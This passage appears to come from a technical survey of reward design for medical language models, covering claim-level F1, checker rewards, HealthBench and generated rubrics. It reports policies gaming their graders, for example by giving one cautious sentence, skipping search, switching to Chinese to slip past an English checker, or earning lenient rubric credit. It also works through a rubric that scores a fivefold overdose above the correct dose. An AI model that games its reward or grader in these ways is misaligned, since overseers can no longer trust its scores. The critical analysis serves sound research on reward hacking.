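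Suppose the conversation contains four claims: the patient has had a cough for two weeks, has no fever and is allergic to penicillin, and the doctor orders a chest X-ray. A note reads "Cough for two weeks, no fever. Lungs clear on examination." It covers two of the four claims, so recall is 0.50. The conversation supports two of the note's three claims, so precision is 0.67. F1 is 0.57 and the reward is 5.7. Adding the penicillin allergy would raise both recall and precision to 0.75, for a reward of 7.5. Adding the X-ray order instead would have the same effect, because every claim has equal weight, regardless of how dangerous it would be to omit.

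Jhaveri and colleagues also tried *reward gating*, which sets the reward to 0 if F1 is below 0.6. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so gating changes the size of the updates as well as their direction.

| F1 of the note | Reward minus mean, ungated | Reward minus mean, gated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.9 | −4.6 |
| 0.62 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
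| 0.75 | +1.1 | +2.9 |

In this made-up group, gating discourages the worst note much more strongly and encourages the middle one, which would otherwise be mildly discouraged. If all three notes score below 0.6, the model learns nothing from them.

The team trained on 800 conversations and tested on 200 others, as well as on ACI-Bench, a separate collection.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on ACI-Bench |
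|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 | 0.753 |
| Three passes | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 | 0.788 |
| Two passes with gating | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that gating speeds up training by one pass. But they report no result for a model trained for two passes without gating, which might have done just as well.

The larger problem is that DocLens supplied both the reward and the test scores. As a separate check, the team used GPT-5 to compare the original and trained models' notes on ACI-Bench. GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer omissions and invented statements in them. On factuality, it chose each model's notes almost equally often, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the gains.

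This comparison was not blind either. The prompt labelled the notes "Base" and "GRPO", always in that order, and no clinician rated them. The policy's instructions told it that its goal was to maximise the F1 score its notes would receive for covering required facts. The experiment shows that a model can learn to raise DocLens scores, but gives only weak evidence that doctors would find the notes better.

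### Fewer claims, fewer contradictions

Because DocLens measures recall, a note loses reward when it leaves things out. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used a claim check without this safeguard. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical literature and answer patients' questions. A checker compared each claim in the answer with the retrieved text and scored it +1 if supported, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted, multiplied by the checker's confidence. With φ as the average of these scores, the reward was

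R = base × (1 + φ) − penalties.

At full confidence, an answer with four supported claims and one contradicted claim has φ = (4 − 1.5)/5 = 0.5, while an answer with a single supported claim has φ = 1. The safest policy is therefore to make only one cautious claim.

The base reward did little to prevent this. It combined exact match with a reference answer, word overlap and a length score that stopped growing at 80 characters. Long free-text answers almost never match a reference exactly, and the model's overlap score before training was only 0.19. So most of the base reward for such an answer would come from the length score, which a single sentence can earn in full.

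With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker counted one claim in this answer and marked it as supported.

Ji and colleagues responded by penalising missing answer tags and answers under 50 characters. The average length recovered to 216 characters, but the model then answered 98% of questions without searching. A bonus of 0.1 for searching raised the search rate to 96.6%, and the average length fell back to 141 characters. Later, under limits on how often it could search and check, the model switched to Chinese, which the English-language checking prompt could not handle properly. An instruction to answer in English stopped the switching.

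The checker marked 86.1% of this model's claims as supported, yet the model's answers had a BERTScore of 0.591 against physicians' answers. Another model scored 0.599 after training with a checker that marked at least 97% of claims neutral and so gave almost no signal. Both scores are higher than the untrained model's 0.538, which suggests that the improvement came from other parts of the training. Ji and colleagues prefer a small medical classifier as the checker, because the model trained with it scored 0.600 and did not develop these shortcuts. Each figure comes from a single training run, and they acknowledge that the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 could be noise. No human rated the answers.

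### A target number of claims

A reward can also remove the advantage of short answers by setting a target for how many claims to make. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this at Baidu with models that explain medical reports to patients. The patient uploads images of a report and asks a question, sometimes after a longer conversation.

A separate model extracts the claims from each answer, and a search program looks for evidence in drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. A verifier then checks whether each claim is supported and relevant to the patient's report or question. Only claims that pass both tests count as valid, so the model being trained cannot raise its score by adding true but irrelevant textbook facts. If the search finds no evidence, the verifier can still accept a claim as established medical consensus, so the reward also depends on the verifier's own knowledge.

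For N claims, of which V are valid, precision is V/N. Coverage is V/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is a target number of claims chosen for the case. The factual reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which simplifies to

R = 2V / (N + K)

as long as V is no greater than K. If K is 6, an answer with two valid claims and no others scores 0.50, while one with six valid claims and two invalid ones scores 0.86.

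Until an answer reaches the target of K valid claims, the same rule applies as for the F1 scores that led summarisers to add extra words. At a reward of 0.8, for example, adding a claim with a 41% chance of being valid raises the expected reward. Once the answer reaches the target, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be valid than the answer's average claim. The target removes the incentive to write one safe sentence, but it encourages some guessing before the model reaches it.

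Xie and colleagues combine this with a weighted checklist for each case, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts and clinicians revise. The checklist covers what a claim check misses, such as whether the answer addresses the patient's main worry, and deducts points for faults such as a dismissive tone. The total reward weights the factual part at 0.4 and the checklist and a format check at 0.3 each.

The table shows results for one 8-billion-parameter model on 250 test cases. GPT-5.2 gave the overall scores.

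| Training | Overall score | Claim precision | Checklist recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.626 | 93.5% | 60.7% |
| Imitation | 1.718 | 94.2% | 63.4% |
| One overall grade as reward | 1.766 | 95.9% | 65.5% |
| Checklist and format | 1.720 | 95.4% | 64.1% |
| Claims and format | 1.748 | 95.8% | 62.8% |
| All three parts | 1.829 | 96.6% | 72.2% |

Neither the claim check nor the checklist alone did better than asking a judge for one overall grade, but combining them did. Retrieval also mattered, since the full reward scored 1.734 without it.

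Three clinicians also compared answers to the 250 cases without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote they preferred G-CARL, apparently by 136 cases to 85 over the model trained by imitation and by 106 to 64 over the model trained on one overall grade. This is much better evidence than GPT-5's comparison of the Oracle notes, but it tests the whole combination, not the claim check alone.

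### Answer keys that leave out correct answers

Claim recall depends on the list of claims it checks. If GPT-4o had left the penicillin allergy off its list in the example above, a note that omitted the allergy could still have scored a perfect 10. Rubrics can also leave out important requirements.

Language models seem prone to this kind of error. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". A 72-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fitted. Smaller models had the same problem, yet three of them scored at least 0.98 when they wrote a short program to apply the rule. These three could express the rule correctly in code but could not reliably produce the full list in one attempt.

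Letting a model reason first can nearly close the gap between judging and listing when a simple rule exists. In that case, reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap from 0.26 to 0.01. When models wrote tests for computer programs and had to work out the correct behaviour from a description, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1. Clinical and legal answers are probably closer to this second case, since no short rule generates all the acceptable ones.

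Asking another model to review the list does not help much. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of synonyms and asked models to correct them. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A reviewer can check the entries on the list, but it has to come up with the missing ones itself. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported words to lists that were already complete.

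To measure the effect on training, the team used GRPO to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to find a word for a given definition and example sentence. They rewarded one version using an answer key written by a 14-billion-parameter model, and the other using the full list of synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database. The model-written key contained only 51% of WordNet's valid answers and included some wrong ones. The team ran six pairs, with everything except the answer key identical within each pair.

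| Reward | Correct according to WordNet | Wrong among outputs the written key accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 26.4% |
| Written key | 72.6% | 17.9% |
| Full key | 91.1% | 4.1% |

The full key won in all six pairs, by an average of 18.5 points.

Wrong entries in the key seem to have done more damage here than omissions, although the paper emphasises omissions. Only about 12% of the model's correct answers went unrewarded, because it mostly gave common words that were in the key. Training neither suppressed correct answers missing from the key nor narrowed the range of answers, although Chen and colleagues had predicted both.

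The 18.5 points probably overstate the harm. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so some answers counted as wrong may be right, and the model trained on the full key learned from the same list used to grade it. The team therefore repeated the experiment with rules about whole numbers from 1 to 100, for which a program can compute every valid answer. Here the written key was much better, with 93% of the valid answers, and the model trained on it scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained on the full key (95.3% against 97.2%). The full key was again ahead in all six pairs.

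Using larger policies did not compensate for a bad key. Training a 72-billion-parameter policy with the same written list of synonyms lowered its score from 74.0% to 70.1%, while training with the full key raised it to 96.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tried having models repair their own keys. A model wrote ten lists, pooled the entries and judged each one, but the results were no better overall than a single list. An outside check worked better on program tests. The team ran each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discarded the set if it rejected that program. This cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to about 5% or less for most models, although only 5–39% of the test sets passed. A clinical reward could be checked in the same way, by scoring notes that clinicians have already approved and looking for missing or mistaken claims in the list whenever a good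 note scores badly.

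## How a list of criteria becomes a reward

Checking claims can show whether an answer is accurate, but a good reply to a patient may also need to ask a question, explain a risk in plain words or avoid a dangerous suggestion. A rubric can list all of these requirements. Researchers used rubrics to test language models before using rubrics to train them. The best-known medical test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025.

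### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model being tested answers the last message in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations came partly from automatic generation and partly from people trying to make models fail. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the answers.

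Each criterion either adds points for something the answer should do, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, or subtracts points for something it should not do, such as giving a wrong dose. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reuses the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, and about 70% of the criteria in that study describe content the answer should include.

GPT-4.1 acts as the grader and checks the answer against one criterion at a time. The score is

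score = points for every criterion the answer meets / sum of all positive points.

An answer that earns 12 of 20 positive points and makes an error worth −5 therefore scores 7/20, or 0.35.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the data behind OpenAI's check of this grader. The data contain 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer meets a criterion. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", of 0.709. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

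GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other. But they disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases, mostly about borderline answers. Missing context in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect.

The check covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, so the 0.709 does not measure how well GPT-4.1 grades them.

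### Longer answers score higher

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The original HealthBench score makes no allowance for this, but a later version, HealthBench Professional, does. For an answer with score s and ℓ characters,

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000).

On HealthBench Professional, c takes off 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, and answers below 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set of conversations, and deducts 7.8 points per 1,000 characters.

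| Model, on HealthBench Hard | Average characters | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 4,100 | 42 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1,700 | 39 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,800 | 38 | 32 |

(Some of these figures follow from the reported lengths and adjusted scores, so they are approximate.)

KMed-31B has the best score before the adjustment and the worst after it. Length can also inflate the apparent benefit of training. In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical fine-tuning raised the HealthBench score of a 70-billion-parameter model by 10.0 points, but the average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After adjusting for length, the gain was 4.6 points.

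The length penalty is crude because it deducts as much for a useful warning as for padding. Developers can also tune their systems to it. *MDIA* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, made of several cooperating models, scored 0.47 on the rubrics with answers under 2,000 characters and 0.71 with answers of 4,000 to 5,000. Because of the penalty, the system was told to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789.

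### From a reference answer to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI used rubrics to train models. Physicians could not write a rubric for every training question, so the team had GPT-4o write them for about 20,000 medical questions. They gave GPT-4o a reference answer to each question as a substitute for an expert's knowledge.

The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the average was 7.5. Each criterion's category determines its weight in the reward: *essential* (1.0), *important* (0.7), *optional* (0.3) or *pitfall* (0.9). A pitfall is a common mistake or omission.

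Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the list into a number. In *explicit aggregation*, the grader gives a separate verdict cⱼ on each criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights wⱼ, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

In *implicit aggregation*, the grader receives the whole list with its category labels and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. The program then rescales that score to between 0 and 1.

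### Grading an answer by hand

One of the paper's examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40. A standard formula gives a total of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

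Suppose the policy writes two answers:

- **Answer A:** "A base deficit of 40 means severe metabolic acidosis, which needs cautious treatment. 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, so give 780 mEq over four hours. Rapid overcorrection carries risks."
- **Answer B:** "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours, then repeat the blood tests."

The table grades them on five of the paper's seven criteria, in shortened form.

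| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | 3.9 in total | 2.2/3.9 = **0.56** | 1.0/3.9 = **0.26** |

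Answer A recommends five times the reference dose and earns more than twice the reward. The instructions to GPT-4o define an essential criterion as one that a response must meet to be valid, but under the formula, an answer without the correct dose loses only 1.0 of 3.9 points.

HealthBench's arithmetic would not fix this by itself. With the points that GPT-4o originally assigned (5, 5, 4 and 2, and −1 for failing to mention the risk), answer A scores 7/16 and answer B scores 4/16. An extra criterion could penalise recommending the full dose, but the instructions limit such penalties to 2 points, so A would still lead with 5/16. B would lead only if the penalty were larger than 3 points.

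A grader that gives one overall score can avoid the problem by treating the wrong dose as decisive, but then nobody can trace the score to particular criteria.

The pitfall in the table is reworded because the original, "Does not mention the risks", would add 0.9 under the formula to an answer that left the risks out. A footnote in *Rubrics as Rewards* says that pitfalls describe good behaviour, so meeting one should add to the reward. But GPT-4o was instructed to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", while the pitfall in the paper's science example says that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption. If the training data mixes these wordings, neither always adding nor always subtracting for a met pitfall would be right.

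### What a criterion can express

Rubrics still have advantages over the rewards in earlier sections. A criterion can set a condition, such as "tells the patient to go to hospital if the pain spreads to the arm", or require a reason. It can also accept a paraphrase and reject a negation, which a keyword list cannot.

People can also read and correct a rubric. A physician who can't program can strike out a bad criterion, and a developer can see which criteria an answer failed. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines rubrics partly by their explicit criteria, each of which a grader can check independently.

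Specific criteria seem to help graders too. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) asked several models to choose between a physician's answer and a bad one. The models chose correctly more often with criteria written for the specific question than with general criteria or none. General criteria often produced ties because both answers met them. But the test was fairly easy, because a model had written each bad answer to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions.

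These advantages depend on how the criteria are worded. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* offer "Mentions that CT does not require contrast" as a model criterion. If a rubric has k criteria of equal weight, and each has the form "mentions X", the reward becomes

r = number of listed items mentioned / k,

which is keyword coverage again. The grader may recognise synonyms that a word-matching program would miss, but the model still earns credit for bringing something up, whatever it goes on to say about it. "You could call emergency services, but it can wait until Monday" meets the criterion "mentions calling emergency services". It would fail "tells the patient to call emergency services now".

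Answer A gets most of its lead over answer B in this way. It mentions the risks of overcorrection immediately after recommending the overcorrection.

### What training with rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues compared rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing it on 1,000 others. Every reward in this table is a single grade from 1 to 10.

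| Basis of the grade | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, compared with 20.4% for imitating expert answers.

The team writes that even its weakest rubric reward significantly surpasses grading against a reference answer, but the two scored 32.0% and 31.7%. Two tables give scores of 35.9% and 37.2% for what appears to be the same rubric setup, so differences of about a point may be noise. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. The team attributes this to the difficulty of anticipating a model's mistakes, though confused wording could be another reason.

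In the main experiments, the models were trained on the team's own medical questions instead of HealthBench conversations. One overall score worked better than adding up separate verdicts, and both beat the base model and its instruction-tuned version, though the paper gives these scores only in a chart. The best rubric reward improved on a grade without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. When the team repeated the comparison with four different graders, the advantage ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points.

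In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the test answers, and the paper does not report answer lengths. Some of the HealthBench gain could therefore come from longer answers or from stylistic habits that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, provides better evidence. Models trained with science rubrics scored up to 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than models trained on grades given without a rubric.

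### Larger rubrics

Later datasets use many more criteria. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions, with an average of more than 30 criteria for each medical question. Their method has three stages:

1. A model writes criteria for a question with an example answer in front of it, which keeps the criteria relevant.
2. Several models do this separately, and a further step merges their lists, because each model tends to overlook different things.
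3. A model examines two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria based on what makes them exceptional.

The third stage is useful for GRPO because a criterion that every answer in a group meets has no effect on training. (Some teams instead change the rubric as training proceeds.)

Li and colleagues wrote new rubrics for the questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* and used them to train Qwen3-14B. The model scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 after training on the original rubrics. Training on their full dataset, with an extra stage of imitation, raised the base model's score from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 published for GPT-5, a much larger model.

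The small model's higher HealthBench score does not mean that it knows more medicine than GPT-5, because scores rise with length and a rubric of more than 30 criteria rewards answers that cover a lot of ground. At 2.9 points per 1,000 characters, about 700 extra characters would account for the whole lead. The model did slightly better than GPT-5 on another medical test, LLMEval-Med (83.2 against 80.0), but the version that Li and colleagues trained on science questions scored only 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7.

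### What generated rubrics leave out

If a rubric omits a requirement, the policy loses no reward for failing to meet it. Dhole and Agichtein found that rubrics written by an off-the-shelf model were a poor match for physicians' rubrics, and that the model wrote better ones when given rubrics for similar questions as examples.

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured completeness in legal due diligence, the examination of a company or supplier before a deal. They had a model search the documents in five ways, for example by contract clause or by following one company's name across several files. They then compared the resulting criteria with rubrics by senior practitioners, with 58 to 73 criteria per task.

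For each of four test tasks, the model proposed between 336 and 478 criteria, which covered 87.6% of the practitioners' criteria. A developer would probably want a shorter list, since each criterion may need a separate call to the grader. When a program selected the best 60 without access to the practitioners' rubric, coverage fell to 34.9%. Selecting 60 with the help of that rubric kept coverage at 87.6%, so a list of 60 could have matched the full list's coverage if the program had selected the right criteria.

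The 34.9% figure probably overstates how hard selection is. The program preferred criteria that resembled others in the pool, which favours near-duplicates. Asking the same model for a rubric in one call gave average coverage of 78%, although the paper does not report how long those rubrics were. The model that wrote the criteria also decided which ones matched, and no human checked its decisions.

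Some of the practitioners' own criteria check only whether a detail is present. One requires the summary to include "total contract value of $43.2 million". Checking only for presence is less of a problem here than with "mentions pneumothorax" in a radiology rubric, because a model is unlikely to guess the figure without finding it in the documents, though it could still use the figure in a false sentence.

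### A cardiology model

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-14B on the heart-related questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each answer, let s be the share of positive points it earns, ρ the share of negative points it incurs and n the number of criteria. Their best reward was

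r = 20 × max(0, s − 0.5ρ)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 log(1 + n) / log 26).

They tested the models on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.362 |
| Separate verdicts, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 0.396 |
| One overall score, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 0.412 |
| The new reward | 0.502 |

The last bracket gives larger rewards for longer rubrics. But the six answers in a GRPO group share one rubric, so the bracket multiplies their rewards by the same number, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Ahmadi and colleagues nonetheless credit part of the gain to this bracket.

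How the two versions treat pitfalls may explain more. The new reward subtracts points for negative criteria, whereas the version with separate verdicts gives pitfalls a weight of +0.9. If a pitfall describes a fault, that version rewards the model for committing it.

The new reward can go wrong in the opposite way. The paper's illustrative rubric gives "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" a weight of −2. If this criterion is applied literally, a safe answer that meets every other criterion has s = 1 and ρ = 1, and earns 44% of the reward that the same answer would earn with unsafe instructions added.

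The test also has weaknesses. The study reports both accuracy and F1, but F1 adds no information because it equals 2a/(1 + a) for every model, where a is the accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers in both training and evaluation, and no physician reviewed them. The study does not report a score for a model after imitation alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the base model came from rubrics.

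### Expert criteria for search queries

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, presented a way to use a small amount of expert time at ICAIF, a conference on AI in finance. The team, from the investment company Vanguard, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team condensed the explanations into four criteria:

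- keeps the intent of the question (weight 0.35)
- keeps names and other key details (0.25)
- makes the query more specific (0.25)
- is a clean, single-line query (0.15)

A grader scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the team compares these scores with the experts' labels to catch a bad rubric. The final reward combines the rubric scores with a measure of how well the search results contain the answer. Despite the financial setting, the experiments used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions.

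| Query | Answer found in top three results |
|---|---|
| Original question | 71.9% |
| Rewrite by a model without reinforcement learning | 67.9% |
| After training on a hit-or-miss reward | 68.0% |
| After training on a graded search reward | 71.9% |
| The same, with the rubric added | 73.6–74.0% |

The headline gain of 6 points is over the hit-or-miss reward, and the gain over using the original question is only 2 points. The graded search reward also includes a form of keyword coverage. It multiplies the score by a factor that rises with the share of the question's words and names that the rewrite keeps, so copying the question earns the maximum factor. Rewrites from the model trained on this reward alone did almost exactly as well as the original questions, as they would if the model had learned to copy most of them.

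A grader uses the rubric to judge the same properties, but in terms of meaning. Adding the rubric improved the results at all three weights the team tried. Two outside models that did not see the rubric also rated the answers built from these search results slightly higher, at about 0.755 on average compared with 0.743.

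## A medical and science experiment that separates grader errors from rubric gaps

A rubric score can rise for two reasons even when the answers have not improved. The grader may credit criteria that the answers do not meet, or the answers may meet more criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric does not cover. A stronger grader helps only with the first problem, so a developer needs to know which one they have. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Scale AI designed to separate the two.

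### Two training graders and three reference graders

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO and rubrics from RubricHub. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions. In each domain, one run took its rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, and the other from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. The other training settings were the same. The policy received the question but not the rubric.

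For evaluation, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics. These reference graders come from three companies, so the results depend less on the quirks of one company's models.

Before training, the team compared possible training graders with the majority verdict of the reference graders, using answers from the untrained model.

| Training grader | Domain | Agreement | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
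|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

(All figures are shares of the grader's verdicts.)

GPT-4o-mini is too lenient more often than too strict, especially in science. Lenient errors are more dangerous in training because the policy can earn reward by writing more of whatever the grader wrongly passes.

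### The exploitation rate

To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria. These are criteria that the training grader starts to mark as met as training moves from one saved version of the policy to the next. The *exploitation rate* is

newly credited criteria that all three reference graders reject / all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the training grader newly credits 20 criteria early in training. The reference graders all accept nine of them, all reject eight, and disagree about three. The exploitation rate is 8/20, or 40%. The three disputed criteria do not count as false credit, so the measure is conservative.

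Now suppose that the training grader newly credits only 12 criteria in a later stretch, and the reference graders again reject eight. The rate rises to 67%, although the number of false credits is the same. So the rate can rise just because genuine improvements have become rarer, even if the policy has found no new way to exploit the grader.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
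| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of the newly credited criteria had been credited wrongly. In medicine, the grader's ordinary errors can explain the starting rate of false credit without any exploitation. The reference graders gave the untrained model about 25% of the available reward, so suppose they accept 25 of every 100 criteria. At its measured error rates, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly fail about seven of those 25 and wrongly pass about ten others. It would then credit 28 criteria, 10 of them falsely, for a false-credit rate of 36%, close to the 39% at the start.

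The same sum for GPT-OSS-120B is 18%, in the middle of its range. The strong grader's rate stayed near what its ordinary mistakes would produce, while the weak grader's rose far above that level. In science, the sum for GPT-4o-mini is 43%, so the rate there was already high at the first measurement. These comparisons are rough because the error rates use majority verdicts, while the exploitation rate requires all three reference graders to agree.

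The policy still improved when trained with the weak grader. In the medical run, the reference graders' score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. But the training grader's score was highest at the end of the run.

HealthBench scores showed a similar decline. GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 of the benchmark's conversations. In the weak-grader run, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its figures give 19%. In the strong-grader run, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

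Larger policies did not prevent exploitation. When the team repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies also earned higher scores from the reference graders.

### Three ways to pass a criterion without meeting it

For each criterion that the training grader wrongly passed, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining the error. A smaller model then sorted the explanations into three main types. One of the medical criteria requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. For each type of error, the table gives an invented answer that a lenient grader might pass.

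| Type of failure | Answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." | The effect on the blood |
| Unstated content credited | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because of normal changes in the blood." | The changes themselves, which the grader has to infer |
| Loose topical matching | "Pregnant women need more iron, and a lack of it can cause anaemia." | The right mechanism, since this one is different |

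The first type also includes lists that are too short, such as two symptoms when the criterion asks for three. The second type includes recommendations that omit the reason the criterion asks for.

The instructions to every grader already addressed the first type by telling the grader to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, with an exception for examples introduced by words such as "including". GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for partial answers, so telling a weak grader to be strict is not enough.

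The third type brings back the weakness of keyword rewards, even if the criterion demands a specific fact.

These explanations assume that the training grader was wrong. GPT-5.4 was one of the three models that had rejected the criterion, and its prompt was to explain why the training grader had been fooled. It could not answer that the criterion was ambiguous or that the reference graders were too strict.

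### How reliable are the reference graders?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the graders against pass-or-fail labels from experts, about 3,200 labels each in medicine and science. The scores below are macro F1, the metric OpenAI used to check its HealthBench grader, but out of 100.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
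| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous verdict of the last three | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' labels support the difference between the weak and strong training graders. But the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did about as well as the reference graders, so the reference graders may be wrong when they unanimously reject a criterion that it passed. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under the strong grader may therefore be reference-grader error.

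The test also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Neither model had been trained against these graders, so the test does not measure how well the graders handle answers from models trained to raise a grader's scores.

Requiring three models to agree adds less protection than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task in which they judged whether one sentence follows from another. If k models make errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

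k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, three such models would be worth 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

The correlation may not be 0.39 for rubric grading, which is a different task, but other work suggests that graders would still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, which makes a panel of frontier models less useful. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of rubric judge.

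If the reference graders share a weakness with the training grader, the exploitation rate will not capture it. An example in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) suggests that this can happen. A criterion required a programmer to combine similar tests. GPT-5.4 passed the work because some of the tests were combined, although others were still repetitive. Passing a partly met criterion is the same kind of failure that GPT-5.4 helped to identify in the weak grader.

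### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper way to tell when real progress stops. Their *self-internalisation gap* measures how much the policy's behaviour would change if it were given the rubric.

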